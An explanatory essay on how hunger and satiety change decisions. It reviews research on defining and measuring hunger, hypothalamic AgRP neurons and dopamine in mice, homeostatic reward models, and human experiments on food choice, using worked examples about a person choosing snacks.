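# How hunger and satiety change what a person decides

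## What are hunger and satiety, and what does it mean for them to change a decision?

Hunger is the state that moves a person to look for food and eat it. Satiety is the state after eating in which that drive is low. Most people move between the two several times a day, and their choices shift as they do. Suppose a colleague offers Anna a bowl of apples and chocolate bars after lunch, and she takes an apple. At five o'clock the colleague offers her the same bowl and she takes a chocolate bar, though she has learned nothing new about either food. Psychologists, neuroscientists, economists and philosophers explain this change differently, partly because they mean different things by "hunger" and "preference".

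### Three senses of hunger

The word "hunger" can mean a need (the body is short of energy), a feeling (the empty stomach, the bad temper), or a desire to eat. These can occur separately, but they are easy to confuse because they tend to arrive together before a meal.

The need for energy has surprisingly little to do with the rest from one meal to the next. The psychologists Rogers and Brunstrom (2016), in *Appetite and energy balancing*, put the energy in a lean adult's fat at about 55 days' supply, and the energy in the whole body at about 180 times that of a lunch. They compare the gut to a saucepan and the body's stores to a bathtub that fills from it. Lunch fills the saucepan and barely changes the level in the bath. What brings back the wish to eat, on their account, is mainly the emptying of the saucepan, together with the prospect of enjoying food. This would explain why people who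 have just exercised eat about as much afterwards as people who have not. It works the other way round too. Endurance athletes who "hit the wall" have run out of stored carbohydrate, a real shortage, and those whom Rogers and Brunstrom asked said it did not feel like normal hunger. (These were informal conversations, so they carry limited weight.)

The feeling of hunger varies a great deal between people. Stevenson, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *The development of interoceptive hunger signals*, cite an earlier study in which 40% of participants reported no abdominal sensations before a meal. They also surveyed 111 students and each student's main childhood caregiver about 43 possible signs of hunger, from a rumbling stomach to feeling cold. The students' answers resembled their own caregiver's slightly more than a stranger's (average correlation 0.42 against 0.34). Children may partly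 learn which sensations mean "hungry", although shared genes could also explain the small difference.

People can even eat while denying that they are hungry. In *Out of Control*, the economist Loewenstein (1996) retells the case of a woman who had gained over a hundred pounds since brain surgery. Asked at lunchtime whether she was hungry, she said no. A few minutes later she pushed other patients aside and stuffed food into her mouth with both hands. Back in the examining room, she again said she wasn't hungry.

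Loewenstein classes hunger as a visceral factor, along with thirst, pain, sexual desire and drug craving. He uses the term for bodily conditions that feel good or bad in themselves (usually bad) and also change how much a person wants various things.

### Desire or compound feeling?

Philosophers disagree about which of these things hunger is. Matthen (2023), in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, argues that it is only a desire to eat. He calls the desire "underived" because a hungry person does not reason her way to it from some wider aim, such as staying healthy. He calls it "pure" because it can make her eat without any accompanying sensation. His dog eats what is in the bowl without knowing that food restores energy or that eating will make the hunger stop. He also argues that relief cannot be the whole point of eating, since someone with an eating disorder could know that no amount of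 food will ever end the hunger and still eat because of it.

Matthen reserves the word "hunger" for the desire to eat that the body's hormonal signals produce, so a person who wants crisps out of boredom and calls it hunger is mistaken. But those signals respond to much more than a shortage of energy, including the time of day, a good smell, company, and even a false belief that the last meal was small. No single fact about the body underlies all of these triggers, so Matthen concludes that hunger pushes a person to eat, rather than reports a fact, when the body's strategy for staying supplied makes it a good moment to eat.

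On the rival view, hunger is a compound of an unpleasant feeling, the bodily sensations that come with lack of food, and a shift of attention that holds the mind on them. Its defenders point out that anything that stops a headache will do, whereas a hungry person normally wants food and would not be satisfied by a pill that took the hunger away. They explain this difference by the role of attention in hunger. The discomfort keeps drawing the person's attention back to her body's condition, so she feels driven to correct it and finds it hard to concentrate on anything else until she has eaten. Looking forward to dinner is pleasant, but they attribute that pleasure to appetite, an attraction to food that hunger awakens and draws on.

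Matthen's argument about sensations seems stronger. If many people feel nothing in the stomach before a meal, a stomach feeling can hardly be part of what hunger is, and a defender who says only that hunger involves "some sensation or other" is not claiming much. His account explains less about why hungry people keep thinking about food, and attention does come up in the experiments on food choice. Matthen also rejects a view he attributes to the philosopher Butlin, that hunger is not a desire and works indirectly, by changing how rewarding food is. These views differ on what changed in Anna between two o'clock and five. Either she has a desire she lacked before, or chocolate has become a better reward, or part of what changed is what she keeps thinking about.

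### Making people hungry, and checking

Experimenters cannot set a person's hunger directly, so they control what the person eats. The stronger studies use a within-subject design, testing the same person once hungry and once fed. *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice* (March and Gluth, 2025) tested 70 people in the laboratory on two visits, each after an overnight fast. On one visit they drank a protein shake worth a quarter of their daily energy needs, and on the other they got nothing. *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger* (Shabat-Simon, Shuster and colleagues, 2018) used a 12-hour fast followed by either sandwiches or no breakfast.

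The easiest way to check the result is to ask participants how hungry they are. They mark a point on a line that runs from "not hungry at all" to "very hungry", and the experimenter converts the mark to a number. In March and Gluth's study, ratings rose by 22 points out of 100 over the hungry session and fell by 36 over the fed one. Ratings also vary as expected with the time since a meal. In *Daily Rhythms of Hunger and Satiety in Healthy Men* (2016), a study of men on restricted sleep, they were lowest an hour and a half after a meal and highest at six and a half hours.

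Blood samples provide a measure of hunger that doesn't depend on what people say. Researchers usually measure ghrelin, a hormone made mainly in the stomach that rises before meals and falls after them. *Metabolic State Alters Economic Decision Making under Risk in Humans* (2010) found that both hunger ratings and ghrelin changed around a meal. But the two are only loosely correlated. Anderson, Hasan and colleagues (2023), in *Endogenous Ghrelin Levels and Perception of Hunger*, pooled 47 studies and found a correlation of 0.43, which means that ghrelin accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in ratings. For the form of ghrelin that stimulates appetite, the correlation was 0.60. These figures may be too high, since most of the trials were small and more of them reached statistical significance than expected for their size. *Effects of Breakfasts with Different Carbohydrate Contents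 and Glycemic Index Values* (2026) found that four hours after breakfast, ghrelin's correlations with hunger and the desire to eat were only about 0.3.

Shabat-Simon and colleagues warn that blood glucose levels are not a consistent measure of hunger either. This may be partly because changes in glucose matter more than the level itself. In *Postprandial Glucose Level Decreases and Appetite in Adults Without Diabetes* (2026), the size of the drop after a meal was more closely related to most appetite ratings than the size of the rise was.

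So Shabat-Simon and colleagues measured alpha-amylase, a starch-digesting enzyme in saliva that increases after eating. They found no correlation between it and people's hunger ratings. They blamed the ratings because people arrived after the same fast on both mornings, yet even before anyone had eaten, they rated themselves hungrier on the day without breakfast. Their enzyme levels did not show this difference. Perhaps participants were partly reporting what they thought the experimenter expected.

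The enzyme is still not a good measure of hunger. Participants' levels after breakfast correlated at 0.84 with their own levels at the same hour without breakfast, so a single saliva reading depends heavily on the person. The team therefore used each person's change within a session, which did distinguish fed mornings from hungry ones. But a change that shows whether someone has eaten does not necessarily show how hungry they are.

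Expecting to be hungry may affect people even when their bodily need for food is unchanged. Al-Awan, Prinea and Skvortsova (2026), in *Expectation shapes hunger and craving*, gave 126 people a sham nerve stimulation behind the ear. Among those told it would make them hungrier, hunger ratings rose about 10 points more than in the control group, but neither how desirable they found foods nor which foods they chose changed. *Mapping expectancy-based appetitive placebo effects onto the brain in women* (2024) used a drink of water instead. Women who expected it to increase their hunger valued food more, and gave more weight to taste, than women who expected it to reduce their hunger. It is therefore unsettled whether expecting hunger is enough to change choices. This matters because people who skip breakfast for a study know that they have skipped it, and March and Gluth concede that they cannot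 rule out expectation effects in their own data.

Some of the disagreement between measures may arise because they measure different things, not because any of them is wrong. Hours since eating give some indication of the state of the gut, ghrelin is one of several signals, and a rating reflects how hungry a person feels, perhaps influenced by expectation. "Hunger state" is a useful general term for how far a person is from having eaten enough, as long as one remembers which of these an experiment measured.

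### Preference and utility

Economists describe Anna's choice in much less detail. A preference ranks one option above another. Suppose the bowl also holds crackers, and after lunch she ranks the apple first, the crackers second and the chocolate last. A utility function gives higher numbers to preferred options, such as 3 for the apple, 2 for the crackers and 1 for the chocolate. Here 30, 5 and 1 would work just as well, because only the order matters. Saying that Anna maximises utility means only that she takes the available option with the highest number. She need not calculate anything or be selfish.

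Nobody can observe a ranking directly, so economists usually infer it from what people pick, an approach called revealed preference. If Anna takes the apple when she could have had the chocolate, they infer that she prefers the apple. This fails for some patterns of choice. If she picks the apple over the crackers, the crackers over the chocolate and the chocolate over the apple, no set of numbers fits her choices, because the apple's number would have to be higher than itself.

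Shabat-Simon and colleagues tested whether hunger makes people contradict themselves in this way. Participants divided tokens between two lotteries 50 times at changing prices, and the researchers counted the choices that no single ranking could explain. Hunger had no detectable effect on that count. The task was about money, and with 46 people in the analysis a small effect could have gone undetected, but the result doesn't support the idea that hungry people are simply muddled.

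A stable utility maximiser assigns the same values to options from one occasion to the next. Anna prefers the apple to the chocolate at two o'clock and the chocolate to the apple at five, but she can still count as one if the value of a snack depends on her state as well as on the snack. Economists call this state-dependent utility.

### Four routes to the chocolate bar

Suppose Anna scores each snack out of ten. The apple gets 5 for taste and 9 for health, and the chocolate gets 8 for taste and 2 for health. After lunch she weights taste at 0.6 and health at 0.4, so the apple's total is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.6 and the chocolate's is 5.6. By five o'clock, any of several changes could put the chocolate ahead.

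| What is different | Apple | Chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (after lunch) | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| The chocolate's taste score rises from 8 to 10 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| The weight on taste rises from 0.6 to 0.8 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Health scores count for half, because she hardly looks at them | 4.8 | 5.2 |

In the second row, hunger has changed what an outcome is worth to her, because the chocolate would now taste better. In the third row, the chocolate would taste the same as before, but she cares more about taste. In the last row, she cares about health as much as before, but the information barely affects her decision. This last case also includes false beliefs, such as if hunger led her to think that dinner was further off than it is.

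In the remaining route, hunger changes the choice without changing the scores. Anna would still put the apple at 6.6 and the chocolate at 5.6 if she stopped to think, but she takes the chocolate without thinking, or despite having thought. Loewenstein thinks that intense visceral states often work like this. His clearest example is a former heroin addict who knew, even as he relapsed, that it was a disaster for him. An afternoon without food is far less intense. Rogers and Brunstrom report that missing a meal, or even several in a row, has small and inconsistent effects on mental performance, and in one of their own experiments eating breakfast made people slightly worse at a memory task.

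Anna ends up with a chocolate bar every time, so researchers cannot tell from her choice alone which route she took. March and Gluth also recorded eye movements and response times, and fitted a model in which a person gathers noisy evidence for each option until one side reaches a threshold. Hunger made people give taste more weight and discount health information more when they weren't looking at it. It did not detectably lower the threshold, although one might expect a lower threshold if hungry people just decided more carelessly. March, Ting and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice*, add another possible route, a lean towards one option before any weighing begins. The water study found such a lean towards accepting food, while March and Gluth found none.

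Only some of these are changes of preference. If Anna considers the same facts as she did at lunch but now cares more about taste, her ranking has changed. If she overlooked the health label, her ranking probably has not changed, and we can test this by pointing to the label and seeing whether she goes back to the apple. If she grabbed the chocolate against her own judgement, her ranking has not changed, but she did not act on it. A strict revealed-preference theorist cannot say this, because they infer her ranking from what she chose.

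The case where chocolate becomes worth more is the hardest to classify. Anna's ranking of the snacks has changed, but she may always have wanted whichever snack she would enjoy most. Loewenstein would resist calling this a change of taste. He uses "tastes" to mean dispositions that are stored in memory and change slowly through experience and reflection, whereas hunger comes and goes with circumstances and has no lasting effect on what a person is disposed to choose. By his definition, Anna still had her taste for apples at five o'clock, even though her preference, in the economist's sense, had changed and would probably change back after dinner.

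## How does the body's need for energy reach a choice?

Anna used very little of her stored energy between lunch and five o'clock, so a shortage of fuel can't explain why she took the chocolate. But the mix of hormones, nutrients and nerve signals that follows a meal did change over the afternoon. Biologists have mostly used mice to trace how these signals affect eating, because the most informative experiments need genetically altered animals with optical fibres in their brains.

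The signals reach the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps regulate eating, drinking and body temperature. Cells there influence the dopamine system, a set of neurons that release the chemical dopamine when an animal encounters a reward or something that predicts one. Areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, help compare the options. In people, the evidence for the middle of this route is incomplete.

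| Step | Evidence in mice | Evidence in people |
|---|---|---|
| Hormones and glucose change around meals | Direct | Direct, from blood samples |
| These changes affect hunger cells in the hypothalamus | Direct, from recordings of the cells | None at the level of single cell types |
| Activity in those cells causes eating | Direct, from switching them on and off | None at the level of single cell types |
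| Hunger strengthens the dopamine response to food | Direct | Indirect, from stronger responses to food after fasting |
| Cortical areas value the options | Partial | Brain scans in which activity follows how much a person values an option |

### From the blood to the hypothalamus

Ghrelin increases an animal's drive to eat. Several other hormones reduce it, including leptin from fat cells, insulin from the pancreas and a group released by the gut. These hormones work on different timescales. Leptin roughly follows the size of the fat stores (the bathtub in Rogers and Brunstrom's analogy), while ghrelin and the gut hormones follow the last meal (the saucepan).

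Some of these signals act on AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that drive food seeking and are active when the body is short of energy. They are named after agouti-related protein, one of the substances they release. They lie where the barrier between blood and brain is partly open, and the review *Neuropeptides at the crossroad of fear and hunger* describes them as sensitive to rising ghrelin and falling glucose.

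Leptin and insulin restrain AgRP neurons and also seem to limit how long the neurons' effects last. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking*, stimulated single AgRP neurons in slices of mouse brain for ten minutes. Over the following hour, the responses of neighbouring cells that normally curb eating to incoming signals fell to 74% of their earlier strength in slices from fed mice and to 47% in slices from mice that had fasted for a day. Bathing the slices in leptin or insulin weakened this effect.

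Glucose has a less consistent effect. Reichenbach, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Metabolic sensing in AgRP neurons integrates homeostatic state with dopamine signalling*, raised the glucose around mouse AgRP neurons from about the level in a fasted brain to that in a fed one. Of 21 cells, ten became more active, seven became less active and four did not react. So glucose does not simply switch hunger off, which may be one more reason why a blood glucose reading is a poor guide to how hungry someone is.

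AgRP neurons' ability to sense fuel still affects behaviour. The same team deleted an enzyme these neurons use to sense it, and then only 11 of 25 cells reacted to glucose. The altered mice learned to work for food as well as normal mice did, and ghrelin still made them eat. But they worked less hard for sugar as a fast went on.

### The puzzle of the quiet cells

Researchers can make AgRP neurons produce a light-sensitive protein and then switch the neurons on with a laser through an optical fibre. This makes well-fed mice eat voraciously. Silencing the neurons reduces eating. In some experiments, adult mice that lost them starved within days, but in others the effect was less drastic.

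In 2015, several laboratories published the first recordings of AgRP neurons in awake mice. The sight and smell of food quieted the cells within seconds, often before the mouse had taken a bite. This was far too fast for the hormonal account that earlier evidence had supported for years, in which hormones change slowly as a mouse goes without food, AgRP neurons become active, the mouse eats, and the hormones return to their old levels and quiet the cells. The recordings also raised a second problem, because if AgRP neurons drive eating, it is odd that their activity drops just as a meal begins.

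The drop in the cells' activity seems to predict the calories to come. When Reichenbach and colleagues gave normal mice a peanut butter chip, the activity fell, and it fell further when the mice encountered the chip again in later sessions. The mice with impaired fuel sensing didn't show this further drop, apparently because they hadn't learned how much energy the chip contained. But predicting that food is coming doesn't explain why the mouse then eats it.

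### Relief, or a better reward?

Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* that activity in hunger neurons is unpleasant, and that animals learn to seek whatever stops it. When they switched the cells on with no food available, mice came to avoid the places and flavours paired with the stimulation. On this view, the quick silencing of these cells at the sight of food brings relief, which teaches the mouse to look for that food again.

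The fall in AgRP neuron activity seems able to produce learning by itself. Reed, Reichenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, stimulated these neurons in fed mice, put the mice in a distinctive box with no food, and stopped the stimulation while they were inside. On a later day, without any stimulation, the mice ate more breakfast cereal in that box than in another familiar one. Silencing the neurons in fasted mice inside an empty box had the same effect. Activating them with a long-acting drug, which caused no sudden drop in activity, did not, even though these mice had cereal in the box.

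But if the activity is unpleasant, mice should work to end it. Betley's team found that they would not, and Chen, Lin and colleagues confirmed this in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016), using a lever that switched off the stimulation for 20 seconds at a time. Mice may not be predisposed to learn that a lever relieves hunger, since in nature only food does, but this explanation makes the theory harder to test.

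Chen and colleagues suspected instead that the cells produce a state that outlasts their activity. To test this, they used a laser to stimulate the cells in well-fed mice for an hour, at a time of day when mice eat little and with no food in the chamber. They provided food only after switching off the laser. The mice ate almost as much as they did after an overnight fast.

One minute of stimulation raised the mice's food intake over the next hour from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. The effect grew with longer stimulation and levelled off at about 30 minutes of it. The effect was only modestly smaller when the mice had to wait 30 minutes for food. After an hour of stimulation, mice also worked for food, pressing the lever that delivered it an average of 223 times and a dummy lever 28 times.

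According to Chen and colleagues, AgRP stimulation makes food more rewarding even after the stimulation ends. They offered mice strawberry and orange gels without calories and noted which one each mouse liked less. For four days, the mice ate that gel just after AgRP stimulation and the other gel without stimulation. When they could choose again, their preference had reversed. Betley's mice avoided flavours that accompanied the stimulation, so timing seems to be crucial. Hunger cell activity makes a flavour less attractive if the two coincide, but more attractive if the flavour comes afterwards.

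The team then gave mice a lever that switched the cells *on*. Mice that had learned to use it with food nearby pressed it eagerly, and kept pressing in a later session without food. Mice that had only used it without food hardly pressed it. So the stimulation, which is not pleasant in itself, seems to become attractive once a mouse has learned how good food is afterwards.

These results conflict less than the two titles suggest. Betley's team measured how unpleasant the neurons' activity is while it lasts and there is nothing to eat. Chen's team measured how that activity changes an animal's response to the food that comes next, and they accept that an unpleasant signal may also help to get an animal searching. Hunger could well be unpleasant before a meal and also make the food more enjoyable. I think the lasting boost better explains the meal itself, since eating continues long after the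 neurons' activity has fallen. Thirst may work differently. Stimulating thirst neurons made mice drink heavily while the laser was on, but an hour of stimulation beforehand had no effect on later drinking.

The gel experiment also counts against Loewenstein's claim that hunger comes and goes without changing a person's tastes. The mice preferred a different flavour the day after the last stimulation, when nothing was making them hungry. In a related test, a single session made mice overeat a new kind of pellet on later days, until they had spent a night with free access to it. If people learn the same way, Anna's habit of eating chocolate when she is hungry could gradually make her like it more after lunch too.

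### Sweetness without calories

If hunger makes food more rewarding, hungry animals should want more of something that tastes good even when it can't feed them. In *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice*, Cassano, Barrile and colleagues (2025) gave mice 40% of their usual food for several days. For four hours each day before feeding, the mice could drink a saccharin solution, which is sweet but has no calories. From the second day of restriction, underfed mice drank more of it than they had at the start, while mice with unlimited food did not. The underfed mice drank the same amount of water as before, so they weren't just thirsty or restless.

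Switching on the AgRP neurons made well-fed mice drink more saccharin as well. The evidence that underfed mice need these cells for the effect is weaker. When a drug was used to inhibit the cells, saccharin intake was 28% of the untreated group's on the second day and 51% on the third, but by the fourth day the groups no longer differed clearly. The drug had no reliable effect when all the days were analyzed together, so the finding depends on comparisons of single days in groups of eight or nine mice. The drug left many of the cells active. It may have failed to silence enough of them, or other cells may take over as a shortage gets worse.

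### The link to dopamine

In adult mice, AgRP neurons do not connect directly to the dopamine neurons of the midbrain. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) worked out much of the path between them in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region important for motivation. Switching on AgRP neurons did not raise the average dopamine level there when nothing else was happening, but it made the dopamine response much larger when food appeared. Inhibiting AgRP neurons in hungry mice shrank that response.

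The effect did not extend to rewards in general. With the cells switched on, the dopamine response to cocaine was smaller than usual, and the response to a plastic tube fell slightly, possibly by chance. The boost also depended on experience, as a chocolate-flavoured pellet produced a modest response the first time and a much larger one once the mice knew the food.

The path seems to work by reducing the inhibition of dopamine neurons. AgRP neurons release neuropeptide Y, which inhibits certain cells in another part of the hypothalamus. Inhibitory signals then reach dopamine neurons about half as often, so the dopamine neurons can respond more strongly when food appears. The team has proposed how those hypothalamic cells connect to the dopamine neurons but has not yet tested this.

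Dopamine matters most at the start of a meal. Silencing dopamine neurons for roughly the first five minutes after food appeared made mice eat less over the following half hour. Silencing them ten minutes later made no difference. In another test, silencing the neurons only when a mouse came close to the food reduced how much the mice ate but not how often they approached it. So approaching food and eating it may depend on partly separate processes, and this dopamine signal seems to matter more for eating.

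Nobody can do these experiments on people. Human brain scans measure changes in blood flow across areas that contain many kinds of cell, so they can't isolate AgRP neurons. They show stronger responses to food and food cues after fasting, and Reichenbach and colleagues cite evidence that fasting biases people's reward systems towards high-calorie food. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, rises with the value a person gives an option, though attention to taste and health also affects that value.

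Laboratory mice are also much hungrier than Anna. Bacharach and colleagues kept some of their mice at 85–90% of normal body weight, and Cassano's mice lost weight for days. In Rogers and Brunstrom's account, these experiments deplete the body's energy stores, whereas an afternoon without food only empties the gut. The same cells probably take part in both, but we can't use the size of an effect in an underfed mouse to predict its size in an office worker before dinner. A hunger hormone also may not affect every kind of decision in people, and at least one study of ghrelin found no effect on their risk taking.

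### When hunger meets fear, pain and thirst

A hungry animal usually has other needs as well, and looking for food can be dangerous. Burnett, Li and colleagues (2016) found that hunger in mice suppressed thirst, anxious behaviour, inborn fears and interest in other mice, though often only when food was accessible. This makes sense, since a mouse gains nothing by ignoring a predator if there is nothing to eat.

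AgRP neurons can produce some of these changes on their own. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which stimulating these neurons led fed mice to seek food despite the threat of electric shocks. They also cite experiments in which one branch of the neurons reduced fear and territorial aggression. Hunger also dulls the lasting pain of inflammation in mice. Stimulating the AgRP neurons that reach a pain-processing area of the hindbrain reduced the animals' reactions to this pain about as much as painkillers did.

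Pain can also suppress the drive to eat. In *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, Phua, Tan and colleagues (2021) activated a set of pain-sensitive neurons in the same hindbrain area. The mice ate less often and were less willing to work for food. Predator smells, stomach upsets and memories of frightening events also put mice off eating, as *Parabrachial-to-parasubthalamic nucleus pathway mediates fear-induced suppression of feeding in male mice* notes. The influence of hunger therefore depends on its strength relative to the animal's other needs and on what the surroundings offer.

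### Reward as a return to a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a mathematical model that covers many of these findings. Each variable that the body regulates, such as temperature or glucose, has a set point, its ideal level. *Drive* measures how far the body is from its set points. The reward of an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

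reward = drive before − drive after

In a simple model, the body has a single energy level with a set point of 100, and drive is the square of the distance from that set point. At a level of 40, the distance is 60, so drive is 3,600. A meal of 20 units raises the level to 60 and cuts drive to 1,600, so the meal is worth the difference, 2,000. At a level of 80, the same meal cuts drive from 400 to zero and is worth only 400. At 100, it pushes the level past the set point and raises drive from zero to 400, so it is worth −400.

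Squaring the distance makes food worth more to a hungrier animal. If drive were simply the distance, the meal would be worth 20 at a level of either 40 or 80. Squaring also makes each extra unit of food worth less than the one before, which makes the animal cautious. At a level of 40, a sure meal of 20 units is worth 2,000. A meal of 40 units would be worth 3,200, so an even chance of 40 units or nothing is worth only 1,600 on average, and the animal should take the sure meal.

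The model can include competing needs. One version raises the animal's distance on each need to the fourth power, adds the results and takes the square root. With only one need, this is the same as squaring the distance. If our animal at an energy level of 40 isn't thirsty, the 20-unit meal is still worth 2,000. If it is also 60 units short of water, the meal is worth only about 1,150.

By the same calculation, 20 units of water would also be worth about 1,150 to the animal, so hunger makes drinking less attractive but still worthwhile. A hungry and thirsty animal should therefore drink if there is no food, which fits the finding that hunger often suppresses other needs only when food is within reach. The weaker dopamine response to cocaine also fits if a strong need for food lowers the value of rewards that don't satisfy it.

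Keramati and Gutkin also use the model to explain why animals should care more about rewards that come sooner. Suppose an animal at a level of 80 lets itself sink to 20 and then climbs to 100. It loses 6,000 in reward by sinking and gains 6,400 by climbing, for a net gain of 400, the same as if it had gone straight from 80 to 100. An animal that weighted all times equally would therefore have no reason to avoid the dangerous detour. Giving more weight to earlier gains and losses makes the detour worse, because the loss comes first.

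Any such theory must explain why food feels rewarding long before digestion changes the body. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals use taste and smell to estimate how much a food will reduce drive, and that this estimate determines the reward. This explains an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight into the stomach, although both satisfied their thirst. It also explains why saccharin is attractive, since its sweetness makes an animal overestimate how much it will reduce drive.

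I find the saccharin explanation incomplete. Cassano's mice had several days to learn that the drink didn't relieve their hunger, yet they drank more as the days went by. This doesn't refute the model, because the mice were also getting hungrier and a meal always followed the saccharin. But we still have to assume either that mice are slow to correct their estimates or that sweetness is rewarding for reasons beyond the calories it predicts.

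The model also doesn't specify which bodily level matters. If it were the energy in Anna's whole body, chocolate would have been worth almost the same to her both times, because one lunch barely changes that total. To explain why the chocolate's value changed, the level has to be something that one lunch can change more, such as how full her gut is or how recently her brain has registered a meal.

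## How does hunger change what people choose to eat?

Hunger makes mice eat more and work harder for food, so we might expect hungry people to buy more food. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and David Kanouse tested this with supermarket shoppers in 1969. Shoppers of normal weight bought more food when they had gone longer without eating, but overweight shoppers did not.

*Field dependent eating and perception as a function of weight and sex* (McArthur and Burstein, 1975) cites the supermarket study as evidence that obese people are relatively insensitive to an empty stomach, an idea the psychologist Stanley Schachter had proposed. According to SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, a series on influential papers about eating, Schachter's experiments suggested that obese people respond more to outside cues, such as the time of day or the sight of food, than to hunger.

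Later evidence doesn't fit this theory well. For *Relationships of consumer characteristics and food deprivation to food purchasing behavior* (1996), researchers asked 198 people outside a large supermarket when they had last eaten, and collected their receipts afterwards. Hunger had no consistent effect on the group as a whole. Normal-weight shoppers tended to buy more food the longer they had gone without eating, while overweight shoppers bought markedly less. If overweight shoppers didn't notice an empty stomach, as the theory holds, hunger shouldn't have changed how much they bought. In *Food accessibility and food choice* (1980), experimenters made desserts in a hospital cafeteria easier or harder to reach. This affected people of all weights equally, although the theory predicts that obese people respond more to outside cues.

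Dieting might explain the difference, although the 1996 study also measured dietary restraint, and the pattern it reports depends on weight. *Restrained and unrestrained eating* (1975) found that people who restrict their eating ate more after a larger first helping, whereas other people ate less. If many overweight shoppers were dieting, a recent meal could have weakened their resolve. The shoppers who had gone longest without food may also have been those trying hardest to eat less, since nobody assigned them to be hungry.

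### Favourite snacks, big portions and short waits

*Beggars Cannot Be Choosers* (Höfling, 2008) studied what hungry people are willing to give up when they choose food. The participants were 51 students who had either fasted for 15 hours or just eaten lunch. Each student ranked eight ordinary snacks, such as crisps, muffins and salted peanuts. Höfling then offered the student's second- and sixth-ranked snacks in a large or a very small portion, available either immediately or in 90 minutes. This made eight offers. The students chose one offer from each of the 28 possible pairs, knowing that they would receive one of their choices.

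Höfling used these choices to calculate how much each feature mattered. The students who had eaten cared most about getting their preferred snack and least about the waiting time. For the hungry students, no feature clearly mattered more than the others. They cared less than the fed students about which snack they got and more about getting it immediately. The journal version, *Hunger induced changes in food choice* (2010), reports the same two differences.

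The evidence on portion size is weaker. March and colleagues list larger portions among the things hungry people prefer, and Höfling's hungry students gave portion size more weight, but chance alone could easily produce a difference that large.

Höfling's main result seems to contradict March and Gluth, who found that hunger *increased* the weight people gave to taste, but the difference may come from what people could trade taste for. Höfling's students could give up their favourite snack for a bigger or faster one, which would relieve their hunger better. March and Gluth's participants could trade taste for health, which does nothing for hunger. A hungry person may well care most about how filling a snack is, then about how much they like it, and least about how healthy it is.

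### Taste against health

At each visit, March and Gluth's participants first rated 66 foods for taste, healthiness, calories and how much they would like to eat them. The foods ranged from cucumber and kiwi to crisps and Oreos. Participants then made 190 choices between two foods while a camera tracked their eyes. Each food appeared as a photograph beside its Nutri-Score, a colour-coded label from A (balanced) to E (unbalanced). The choices were real because the laboratory stocked all 66 foods and gave participants one they had chosen.

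The main analysis used the choices in which one food was tastier and the other healthier. People usually took the tastier food even after drinking the shake, and hunger raised the odds of taking it by about 31%. Someone who took the tastier food 60 times out of 100 when fed would take it about 66 times when hungry. The true effect could be much smaller or larger, since the data fit anything from a 3% to a 68% rise in the odds.

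The effect was much stronger when March and Gluth compared high-calorie with low-calorie foods instead. The foods that people rated as healthy were mostly the low-calorie ones, so participants who seemed to be neglecting their health may have been looking for energy, at least in part. That would make the result more like Höfling's, where hungry students put more weight on a feature that would relieve their hunger.

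The evidence that hunger makes people choose more indulgent food is mixed, according to Otterbring, Folwarczny and Gasiorowska (2024) in *The impact of hunger on indulgent food choices*. In their own study of 461 people, the link between hunger and indulgent choices depended on how concerned people were about healthy eating.

### How a decision builds up

March and Gluth explained their results with an evidence-accumulation model, which treats a decision as a running total of evidence. Suppose Anna is choosing between a doughnut and a yoghurt. At each moment she gets a rough impression of which is better. Impressions favouring the doughnut raise the total, and those favouring the yoghurt lower it. The impressions are noisy, so the total fluctuates. She takes the doughnut if the total reaches an upper threshold first, or the yoghurt if it reaches a lower one first.

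The *drift rate* is the average speed and direction of the total. If one food is much better, the total moves quickly toward that food's threshold, and Anna chooses fast and consistently. If the foods are nearly equal, the noise matters more, so she takes longer and may choose differently the next time. Researchers can therefore test the model against response times as well as choices.

In the simplest version, the drift rate is proportional to the difference in value between the two foods:

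difference = *w* × (difference in taste) + (1 − *w*) × (difference in health)

Here *w* is the weight on taste, between 0 and 1. March and Gluth's estimates of *w* centre on roughly 0.76 when people were fed and 0.86 when they were hungry. Suppose Anna rates the doughnut 8 for taste and 1 for health, and the yoghurt 6 for taste and 9 for health. The doughnut is 2 points higher on taste, and the yoghurt is 8 points higher on health.

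| | Pull of taste towards the doughnut | Pull of health towards the yoghurt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed (*w* = 0.76) | 0.76 × 2 = 1.52 | 0.24 × 8 = 1.92 | Yoghurt ahead by 0.40 |
| Hungry (*w* = 0.86) | 0.86 × 2 = 1.72 | 0.14 × 8 = 1.12 | Doughnut ahead by 0.60 |

Anna's favoured food changes at a weight of 0.8, although all four ratings stay the same. Because of the noise, she won't always choose the food she favours. At one noise level, for example, she would choose the doughnut 40% of the time when fed and 65% when hungry.

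This happens only when the foods are closely matched. If the yoghurt scored only 3 for taste, the doughnut would be well ahead whether the person was hungry or full. This may be why a clear shift in the weight people gave to taste changed only a few choices in every hundred.

### Looking away from the label

Besides changing the weight on taste, hunger changed how people used health information they weren't looking at. In March and Gluth's fuller model, information counts for less while a person is looking at something else. They compared eight versions of the model, and those that included where people looked fitted the data much better than those that didn't. In the best version, hunger increased this discounting for health information but had no clear effect on it for taste.

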